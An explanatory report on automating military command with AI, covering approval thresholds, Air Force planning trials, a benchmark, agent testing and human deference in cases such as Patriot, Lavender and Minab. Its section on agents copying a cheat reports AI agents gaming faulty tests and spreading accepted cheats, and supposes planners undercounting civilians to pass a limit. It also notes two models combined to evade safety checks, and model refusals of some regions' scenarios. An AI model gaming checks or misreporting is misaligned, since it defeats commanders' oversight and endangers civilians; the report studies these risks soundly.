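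Congress has considered a similar extension for conventional war. A House proposal would require Pentagon guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The proposal covers planning, target development and recommendations to attack, so it would apply to the machine planners that Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out.

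### A decision table for the river

The following table shows how this view might apply to the river. It assumes the colonel has set a limit of two expected civilian deaths, above which a strike needs the colonel's own approval.

| Decision | Reversibility | Civilian risk | Political effect | Time available | Who must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to search another area | Easy to reverse | Very low | None | Seconds | Machine |
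| Destroy bridging vehicles at the northern bridge, with nobody nearby | Irreversible, but within the plan | Low | Low | Minutes | Captain, who may approve such strikes for an hour at a time |
| Strike a bridging truck with refugees on it | Irreversible | High | High | Minutes | Captain up to the limit, colonel above it |
| Attack troops who may be surrendering | Irreversible | Low | High | Seconds to minutes | Captain, while the drone team holds fire |
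| Move the main defence to the ford | Reversible until the reserves move | High | High | An hour or more | Colonel |
| Let the column cross | Irreversible once it is over | Uncertain | High | Hours | Division commander |
| Allow fire across the border | Irreversible | Unknown | Could bring in the neutral state | Hours if foreseen, minutes if not | Division commander, with the government's consent |

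The captain can only decide whether the troops are surrendering. If they are, no commander at any level may order an attack on them.

The battalion commander does not appear in the last column. An army could therefore automate the battalion commander's job and keep a human captain below it, instead of replacing commanders from the bottom up. The captain is needed because someone with a current view of the crossing must decide about refugees and surrender. The battalion's program would still have to pass the limit concerning the border down to the captain and send the captain's questions up to the colonel without delay.

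Knowledge and authority may be at different levels of command. The captain can see the families on the truck, but the colonel knows how much it matters if the column crosses tonight. The army can send what the captain sees up to the colonel or send the colonel's reasons down to the captain. The coalition against Islamic State mostly gave authority to lower levels because waiting for approval meant losing targets. At the river, the colonel could tell the captain beforehand how many hours' delay the brigade needs, so the captain can judge a strike without calling.

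A table also needs a default for when the person it names cannot be reached. If the colonel left that default to software, a machine would make the decision whenever the enemy jammed the radio. When the brigade starts an attack, the safer default is to hold fire, even if this lets some vehicles across. For a missile heading towards the command post, the colonel can authorise automatic defence in advance.

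### Recognising a threshold

Software can enforce limits of place and time fairly easily. A limit on expected civilian deaths is much harder to enforce, because somebody has to estimate the deaths first. If the targeting software makes the estimate, it also determines which officer decides. Suppose it detects two people on a truck but misses six more lying under the tarpaulin. The estimate then falls within the captain's limit, so the strike is never referred to the colonel.

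People have also found it difficult to estimate civilian harm before a strike. In the war against Islamic State, officials told Military Times that analysts watched hours of video to learn when civilians were least likely to be near a target. Most strikes hit targets that had just appeared, which left no time for this. By April 2016 the military had acknowledged 26 civilians killed or wounded by more than 40,000 bombs, and a senior official called it a virtual certainty that the real toll was higher. A threshold based on such estimates will miss some of the cases it is meant to catch.

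Conditions outside the plan are even harder for software to judge, because it may fit an unfamiliar scene into a familiar category. A program trained on military columns might label a tractor full of families as a supply vehicle, with high confidence. A sensible precaution is to trigger the checkpoint on signs that need little interpretation, such as any movement on foot near the target or any vehicle type missing from the order. The captain would receive many needless calls, and the army would have to keep enough people awake to answer them. The army could also compare the logs with what drones found afterwards, and lower the threshold if the software had often undercounted.

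An enemy may also exploit the thresholds. Just Security's *Changes to Rules of Engagement Approval Levels and Civilian Casualties* discusses Islamic State's tactic of packing civilians into a building and then trying to draw an attack on it. At the river, an enemy who had worked out the colonel's limit could put three civilians on every bridging truck, a war crime that might still succeed in delaying each strike. The colonel could keep the exact number secret and change it, though secrecy would also make the limit harder for outsiders to check.

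### When commanders loosen the rules

Armies can loosen a threshold when it gets in their way. The coalition did so twice in about a year, moving approval to lower levels of command and raising the permitted number of civilian casualties in several areas. Automation may make this more tempting, because a commander could stop thousands of later decisions from reaching a person by changing one number in the software.

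Supporters can answer that any rule on human judgment can be loosened. An army can also reinterpret "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that change is harder to spot than a cutoff that goes from zero to ten. A written threshold at least shows what commanders changed and when, if the log records it. The army could also bar commanders from loosening their own limits, so that the colonel would need the division commander's approval to raise the limit from two to five. The higher limit could also expire after a few hours, as permissions for a city block sometimes did. These safeguards are weaker if the whole chain of command wants to move faster. A limit in law, such as the proposed ban on AI launch decisions, is harder to change during a war.

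### Harm in small amounts

Many small actions can together have a large effect without any one of them crossing a threshold. If the captain approves twenty strikes that are each likely to kill one civilian, every strike is within the colonel's limit of two, but together they may kill twenty people. Islamic State's opponents had the same problem because their civilian casualty cutoff applied to each strike.

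A running total would catch much of this. The colonel could require a new decision whenever the expected deaths since the last one reach five. Totals work less well for political effects. Suppose the drones strike 900 metres from the border, then 700, then 550, always outside the colonel's 500-metre limit. The neutral government may think an attack is coming towards it, especially if machines make all three strikes within a minute. Software could raise an alarm when strikes move steadily closer to the border, but only if a designer had thought of that pattern. To catch patterns the designers missed, an officer in the brigade would have to read the log during the battle and have the authority to stop the strikes.

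## Whether machine planners can do the work of a staff

An army that keeps people at only some levels of command, or gives its commanders very small staffs, has to trust machines with much of the planning. The most detailed public figures on how well machines plan come from the U.S. Air Force, which has run a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas since April 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies build planning tools at the trials, and military crews try them out. The evaluators judged actual plans, unlike the language models that scored CSIS's staff designs from written descriptions.

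### The DASH trials of 2025

The three trials of 2025 dealt with different parts of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight.

| Trial | Task | Time taken | Quality of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Solve problems such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | Decisions seven times faster with AI | Machine errors on par with human errors |
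| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon for each target | People 16 minutes, software about 8 seconds | Accuracy on par with people, with some unworkable plans |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Produce whole courses of action | People about 19 minutes, software under a minute | 48% of human plans viable, 97% for the best tool |

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the first trial, in which American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with AI tools. They produced three times as many valid solutions with the tools, though practice on the first scenario may explain part of the gain.

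For DASH-2, six companies and one military team watched crews work without help and then built tools for them. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A single change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

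Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the trials, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software generated ten courses of action and the human team three, but not all of the software's were viable. It might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day.

The eight seconds cover only the software's work. If an officer needs a minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole task takes about ten minutes instead of 16, a useful gain but far less than a hundredfold one. At the same pace, one person would need five hours to check the 300 solutions that each of the two most prolific tools produced for a typical problem. An army could have software discard the bad plans, but the quality of the result would then depend on that software.

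### The 97 percent figure

DASH-3 came closest to staff work. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain, and tools from seven teams, had to plan an airstrike, redirect aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled, drifting navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the crews' plans.

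The 97 percent is one tool's score. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, the number of plans behind each percentage, or the test a plan had to pass to count as viable. In a follow-up interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said the comparison favoured the software because the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use.

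The crews had about 20 pages of the same material to read and an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress, and many forgot or misremembered what they had read. Experienced planners with a familiar problem would probably have scored well above 48 percent.

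The result still matters, because staffs in war often face unfamiliar problems with too little time. It shows that software can beat hurried people when engineers have prepared its data well, but not that it would do as well with the late and contradictory reports of a real battle. The trial also did not fully include weather, which is the problem in Claude's example of a bad plan. The organisers introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

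Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's planning model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, found some of the machine's plans to be "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation for her own work, which suggests the machine is more useful as an assistant to a staff than as a replacement for one.

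### Trials in 2026

The Air Force held a larger trial, called MASH, in May 2026. An orchestrator built by the Air Force Research Laboratory linked tools from different companies and, Executive Gov reports, let the companies exchange data across their software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in early July that analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*).

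Another DASH trial followed that month. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* says the task was to recommend actions against targets and rapidly generate courses of action. Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that a member of the Space Force led the crew and that researchers measured the operators' workload. None of these accounts gives the share of plans that were viable, so the best public figures on plan quality still come from DASH-3, whose tools are more than a year old. Current tools may well be better, but the Air Force has not yet published evidence that they are.

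### A flawed plan at the War College

On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played an Army War College game set in the Pacific. One team started from a plan produced by Donovan, a Scale AI platform running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start, but it used Donovan as soon as the rules allowed.

Donovan's first plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources, and the team based its thinking on that plan. The players noticed the flaw about thirty minutes into the game, but one still objected that "the machine said it was okay". According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the delay nearly made the team lose.

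In an exercise on 1 July, new Army strategists had to draft American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan's output didn't either. A good human staff officer might have asked about Taiwan anyway, though none of these students did.

Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and neither game included a measured comparison with a team that planned without AI. Current models are far better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, so they should be much less likely to overlook a shortage of ships or fuel. They would probably also mention Taiwan. But a better model would not necessarily reduce the officers' deference to the plan, because that came from the people in the team. It could even increase their deference, since officers who rarely find mistakes in the machine's work have less reason to look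 for them.

### AI as a corps headquarters

Instructors at the Army's Command and General Staff College gave AI a more senior role. In a two-week exercise, 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division, which had to cross a river and pass through another division's lines. Normally a cell of instructors plays the corps headquarters above the division. This time the cell was one medical service officer with little targeting experience, so the college used AI to produce most of what that headquarters would send.

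The instructors gave the software Army manuals, the corps's original order and the students' briefing slides. It produced daily updates on three divisions, reports of damage to the enemy and new questions for intelligence officers. When the instructors simulated a neighbouring division falling twelve hours behind, the software identified a possible gap between the two units. The instructors fed its summaries back to it, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead.

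*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), written by a tactics teacher at the college, considers this a success for training because it let one non-specialist officer keep a whole division staff busy. The paper also warns that such software can invent plausible damage reports and produce long but shallow documents. Intelligence and executive summaries had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years but now averaged 20. They included an updated commander's intent, which the commander is meant to write.

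The exercise is weak evidence about real command. It had no comparison group, and nobody scored the corps's decisions. More importantly, the corps existed only in the exercise. If the software reported that a neighbouring division had destroyed twelve rocket launchers, the report became true for the students. In a war, the launchers might still be there, and software that used its own earlier summaries as input could treat the mistake as an established fact.

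### A benchmark drawn from 136 conflicts

Benchmarks allow fairer comparisons between models because every model receives the same problems. For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, each limited to a particular engagement or local campaign. They removed the names of countries and places and asked nine models what to do. Three language models graded the answers for choice of target, use of resources, timing and protection of one's own forces, using checklists written by military lawyers. A perfect score was 1.

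| Model | Open or desert terrain | Urban terrain | Force ratio above 3 to 1 | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 82.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini, a small model | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 35.0% |

Every model did worse in cities and when one side was much stronger. Most legal violations happened because a model failed to recognise that a rule applied, not because it recognised the rule and broke it. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent of the total. Models with a separate reasoning mode made fewer such mistakes when they used it.

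The small models matter because a company or a drone team may lose its link to a distant data centre and have to run software on its own hardware. Li and colleagues tested three on a gaming laptop. Compression, which makes models smaller and faster, further damaged their judgment. Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance fell from 31 percent to 7.5 percent, and even the compressed models usually took more than five seconds to answer. An army that automated from the bottom up would therefore start at the levels where it might have to rely on the weakest models.

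Refusals are another problem. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of the scenarios, and all three leading commercial models refused those linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict while answering comparable ones from the former Soviet Union. A commander could not depend on a planner that helped in some regions but not others, though a military version could be trained to avoid this.

Three of the tested models, including the two highest scorers, also judged the answers, which may have raised the scores of answers like their own. Li and colleagues ran the test in January and February 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models. The ranking of the difficulties may stay valid longer than the scores, because a crowded city will remain harder to plan for than an empty desert.

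### What each echelon needs from a planner

These tests cover only parts of the chain of command. The Air Force's crews do not match any level of army command exactly, but their problems resemble those of the cell that runs a division's current operations.

| Echelon | What a planner has to do | Nearest of these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Drone team | Match weapons to targets within seconds | DASH-2, with aircraft and other weapons |
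| Company | Fit one task to particular ground and particular soldiers within an hour or so | WARBENCH, on paper |
| Battalion | Keep several companies in step and adjust them during the fight | None |
| Brigade | Combine infantry, artillery, engineers and supply for days | None |
| Division | Run the current fight while planning several days ahead | DASH-3, for short problems only |
| Corps | Fit divisions and their supplies together for a whole battle | The staff college exercise, without scores |
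| Theatre | Connect forces to a campaign's political purpose | The War College games, as anecdotes |

The largest gap in the evidence is at the battalion and brigade levels, where the river case uses machines most. A brigade's planner would have to choose between the bridge and the ford, move shells and bridging equipment there in time, and keep revising the plan for a day or more as reports came in. None of the tests above scored software on a task that long or measured whether human units could carry out the resulting orders.

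The tests also mostly supply the relevant facts in advance. DASH-3's briefing contained the commander's intent and the chance that each missile would defeat its target, but the planner at the river would receive no document about families who cross the border to fish. The Taiwan exercise came closest to testing whether software can detect that something is missing from its briefing. The software failed, but it was an old model and a single exercise.

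### Three planners in a row

If machines plan for the brigade, the battalion and the company, each planner works from the plan made at the level above, so a flaw at any level can spoil the company's orders. The simplest estimate assumes that the planners make mistakes independently and nobody corrects them, so the chance that all three plans are sound is the product of the three separate chances. If each plan has a 97 percent chance of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is about 91 percent. At 70 percent each, the share of valid recommendations from the weaker DASH-2 algorithm, it is 34 percent.

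Even the better figure is worrying if the planners work continuously. A chain that revised its orders every half hour would produce 24 sets in twelve hours, and on average about two of them would contain a serious flaw.

The estimate is too crude to use as a prediction. The table below shows how the result changes if checks at each level fix half of the flawed plans, or if the three planners always succeed or fail together.

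| Each planner's chance of a sound plan | Independent errors, no correction | Independent errors, half repaired | Planners that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| 70% | 34% | 61% | 70% |
| 48% | 11% | 41% | 48% |

The bottom row uses the human score from DASH-3. If the simplest estimate were right, three human staffs of that quality would produce sound orders at every level only about one time in nine. Real armies presumably do better, because their staffs usually face more familiar problems and correct one another. For example, a battalion officer who receives an impossible order calls the brigade. An army that removes these officers also loses their corrections, unless it builds a substitute into the software.

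The last column has the highest figures, but the arrangement it describes is dangerous because planners from one supplier might all be wrong about the depth of the river. This chain goes wrong less often than one with independent errors, since three separate chances of failure have become one. When it does go wrong, all three plans contain the same mistake, so a colonel who compares them finds that they agree and may take this as confirmation. Using different suppliers at different levels would make a disagreement more likely, and a disagreement would at least give someone a reason to check the depth.

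A planner's score in a trial may not predict how well it would work in a chain of planners either. The best tool in DASH-3 worked from data that its makers had carefully prepared. A battalion's planner would work from what the brigade's planner had written, including its mistakes and ambiguities. MASH is the nearest public trial to such a chain, since its tools passed data to one another, but they handled different steps of battle management rather than different levels of command.

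### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Armies normally test parts before assembling them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether this approach works for AI agents. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They found that the practices rely on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. The examples below apply these assumptions to the river.

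| What testers assume | How a planner at the river could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort its behaviour into types and test a few of each | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main force unguarded |
| They know what information it will receive | It chooses which drones and databases to consult |
| They know which systems it will connect to | An ally's software joins the network during the battle |
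| Repeating a test shows how it usually behaves | Small early differences lead to very different plans |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory has changed by the third night, but its software has not |
| Its objective stays fixed | It starts to treat saving drones as more important than holding the far bank |
| Parts that work alone will work together | One plan puts the artillery at the bridge while another sends the shells to the ford |
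| A person can understand it and step in | It revises orders faster than the colonel can read them |

In one of their scenarios, a system coordinates the strategic, operational and tactical levels of a campaign. It turns direction from the top into guidance for the levels below and changes priorities without waiting for a request. Software agents at each level exchange summaries in ordinary language. If the system suddenly moves artillery from one division to another, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander's intent. The order looks the same in both cases, and it triggers further orders at every level below before anyone knows which happened.

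An error can also seem more certain as agents pass it on. "The river may be too deep to ford" in a scout's report might become "the river cannot be forded" in the brigade's summary and a fixed assumption in the battalion's plan. This can happen among human officers too, but they can usually remember or ask where a claim came from. Software can keep track of the source only if engineers have designed it to.

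Richard and colleagues cite an experiment on how models that are safe separately can be unsafe together. An attacker got unsafe results less than 3 percent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 percent of the time by combining them. The experiment illustrates why certifying each planner separately would not be enough, although it did not involve military planning.

Critics of fielding a chain of machine planners acknowledge that they infer their argument largely from how agents and testing methods work. They have not tested a command system, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The burden of proof should still fall on those who want to field such a chain, because testing each planner separately does not test the whole chain.

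### Claims that tests can still support

Testing can't currently support a general claim such as "this system plans safely for a brigade". Richard and colleagues think that it could support narrower ones, provided that some of the newer methods mature. At the river, they might look like this:

- **A limited mission.** The planner is acceptable for defending a river line with one brigade and a stated list of data sources, and for nothing else.
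- **A sound process.** Testers check the steps that led to a plan as well as the plan, so that a good answer based on a false river depth counts as a failure.
- **Rules that other software enforces.** A separate program blocks any order that would put fire within 500 metres of the border.
- **A known spread of results.** Testers run the same case many times and report how much the plans differ.

Showing that a machine planner rarely fails takes many test runs. A planner that failed 3 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing a hundred independent runs without a failure. A clean record over a hundred runs is therefore fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 3 percent, but testers would need about three hundred clean runs to show with the same confidence that it is below 1 percent. Ten successful runs show very little, because a planner with a 3 percent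 failure rate would pass all ten about 74 percent of the time.

A chain also needs its own tests. Engineers have long planted faults in systems to see whether anything catches them, and Richard and colleagues suggest doing this where one agent hands work to another. Testers could put the wrong river depth into the brigade's order and record whether the battalion's planner flags the error, repeats it or makes it worse. They could then repeat the test with a different supplier's planner at the battalion. These tests would measure what share of errors the checks repair, replacing the guess of half used in the table above.

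Some evidence about an agent can come only from use, because its memory changes during a campaign. Richard and colleagues therefore want each approval to specify the conditions under which it expires and name who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Adding or replacing a planner should reopen the question of whether the whole chain is safe. In a war, this could mean retesting a brigade's software between battles, which commanders would be tempted to skip.

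### Agents that copy a cheat

A chain of planners could also develop habits that none of its members shows alone. The best evidence comes from programming. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. In each task, one of the tests of the agents' code was faulty. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

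When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents followed a single cheater, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents copied it despite a warning.

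The results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The agents in the large networks followed the rule again when they received a new problem. Vaid tested only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often military planners would cheat.

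Machine planners could pick up ways of cheating from one another's approved plans. Suppose software automatically approves any plan whose expected civilian deaths fall within the colonel's limit. One battalion's planner gets a plan approved by counting only the people a camera has clearly identified, leaving out anyone under a tarpaulin. Other battalions' planners can read the approved plan and may start to count the same way. Testing each planner alone would probably miss this. Testers would have to run the planners together, with such a plan already in the shared record, and count how many copied its method.

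## Whether approval from a higher level amounts to judgment

Testing will miss some bad plans, so an army that automates several levels of command relies on a person above the machines to reject them. Under the strictest of the four positions, that person is close to the target. Under the other three, someone higher up may approve a plan that machines wrote using information machines collected.

An approval counts as human judgment only if the person could have refused for a good reason. That takes five things:

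- **Time** to examine the case at hand.
- **Independent information**, from a source other than the one behind the proposal.
- **Competence** in the kind of fighting involved and in the mistakes the software tends to make.
- **Authority to refuse**, or to send the proposal back with questions.
- **No penalty for refusing**, such as a reputation for slowing everyone down.

If everything the colonel knows about the ford comes from the planner's own summary, the colonel can do little more than check whether the plan to defend it is consistent. This would be true even if the colonel had an hour to review the plan and would not be punished for rejecting it.

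### How readily people defer

People can defer to a machine even when better evidence is in front of them. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about 65 percent followed the aid. These students had independent information and were free to ignore the machine, so having both doesn't guarantee that people will use them.

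Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military task on a much larger scale in a study published in 2024. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first guess, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser sounded.

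Deference depended on how much people knew about AI. People with the least experience of it tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore make an army officer more deferential than no course at all. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected how often people changed their minds.

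Participants were members of the public, with no lives at stake and no general waiting for their answers. The pressures of a headquarters could shift officers' answers in either direction. Officers know more about aircraft than most people do, but the Army War College players who built on a flawed machine plan had plenty of expertise too. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that tests of the models themselves reveal little about how people and software behave together in a hierarchy under time pressure.

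### One person and a hundred robots

The best evidence that one person can oversee many machines comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In its final field trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a swarm of drones and small ground vehicles searched a mock town. One "swarm commander" wearing a virtual reality headset assigned tactics, such as surrounding a building, to groups of robots. The software then worked out which robot went where.

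Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and concluded that one person could supervise more than 100 robots. The estimated workload crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

This result weakens the claim that a swarm must overwhelm anyone in charge of it, although it rests on very few commanders. The trial measured whether a person could keep a swarm working, and that kind of supervision leaves most of the details to software. The targets were markers and devices that the organisers had placed in the town, so the commander never had to decide whether a family was inside a building. If each of 100 armed drones proposed one target every ten minutes, the commander would receive ten proposals a minute and have six seconds for each. A commander who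 could comfortably direct the search would have no chance of judging attacks at that rate.

### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American air defence units showed how little a human check can add. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had trained to recognise generic threats but had little practice in spotting false alarms.

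Ten days later Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre recounts this in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to be "ready" as a precaution. But the system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to fire. A person at a higher level had in effect approved an attack without intending to.

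The Defense Science Board later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Those procedures suited a massed missile attack, which never came. The board counted about 41,000 allied flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. A crew that kept this ratio in mind would have treated any alarm with suspicion, but the crews' displays and training gave them no reason to do so.

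The crews were at the controls and had authority to refuse, but they lacked time, a second source of information and practice in doubting the system. An army can provide that practice before a war, though it would not give crews more than a minute to decide.

### Who approved Israel's target lists

Israel's war in Gaza raised the same problem at a much larger scale. Six Israeli intelligence officers described software called Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 article in the magazine *+972*. Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak it had marked some 37,000. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said that after a sample check found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time, the army let them adopt its lists without examining the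 underlying intelligence.

At that error rate, 37,000 names would include about 3,700 people with little or no connection to an armed group. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of them, because most people the software wrongly marked would also be men. Twenty seconds might be enough for a useful check, but the target's sex was rarely in doubt.

The Israeli military disputes the account. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and denies that the database is a list of people to attack. It says that analysts must verify each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm in every strike. The military may be describing its rules, while the other account describes a practice that departed from them. Records of how long each reviewer had a file open could largely settle the dispute, but outsiders don't have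 them.

The level of approval is somewhat clearer. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Before the war, they could have approved far fewer strikes on that scale. Israel therefore moved approval down the chain of command at about the time software began to supply more targets, and each change increased the effect of the other.

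### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and paused with a ceasefire in April. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, gives the same figure. CENTCOM first reported more than 1,250 targets in two days, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, and then about 6,000 in the first 13 days, in an earlier fact sheet.

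The last column below divides a twelve-hour shift by the daily number of targets, as if one officer had to approve them all.

| Period | Targets | Targets per day | Minutes for each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 days | 1,250 | 625 | 1.2 |
| First 13 days | 6,000 | 462 | 1.6 |
| All 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | 2.1 |

These figures are a basis for comparison and don't show what anyone did. A theatre headquarters has many officers, and staff can study most targets long before a war. Caine counted 4,000 of the 13,000 as "dynamic", meaning they appeared once aircraft were already in the air. Planners could have examined the other 9,000 or so in advance, but not the dynamic ones, which averaged about 105 a day.

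No single commander can have judged each of the campaign's targets personally, so a statement that "the commander" approved them must mean either that subordinates judged them or that the commander approved whole lists. Giving every target 20 minutes would have taken ten officers a day on average, and 18 in the opening two days. A theatre headquarters can find that many people, but the judgment would then belong to those officers, who may be majors, and the general would be approving their work.

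Lower levels of command have fewer people to make targeting decisions. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco described how the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. The corps wanted its targeting team of about 20 people to make 1,000 decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss, which would give each person 72 seconds per decision if they divided the work equally. A battalion or company would have only one officer, or a handful, to make such decisions.

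Software now supplies much of what these officers see. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command already uses the system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a video quoted by ABC 17 News that Maven moves possible targets into a "workflow" for leaders to consider, which used to take eight or nine separate systems. Moving information between those systems by hand was slow, but it gave officers a reason to read it.

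Retired generals who favour the technology accept it as long as people make the decisions. According to Task & Purpose, Joseph Votel supports AI in target selection because it can search far more data than people can, and Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The distinction is sound as a matter of formal authority, but it is less useful for telling whether a person who approves a target every 72 seconds is in control.

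### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, but other counts are lower. An initial American inquiry found that U.S. forces were probably responsible. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The building had been inside the base until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times.

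The failure began years before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data classified the building as part of a military site.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders.
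3. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The satellite images they used were seven years old.
4. The site remained on Central Command's target list, which military lawyers also examine.
5. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. With only outdated information, they would have had little reason to question it.

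No public evidence shows that AI put the school on the list. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame. It also reported that Claude does not directly create targets, although it works with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti's sources, who are former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blame the human analysts who built the list. They think software might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images, or just by searching the internet, where the school had a website.

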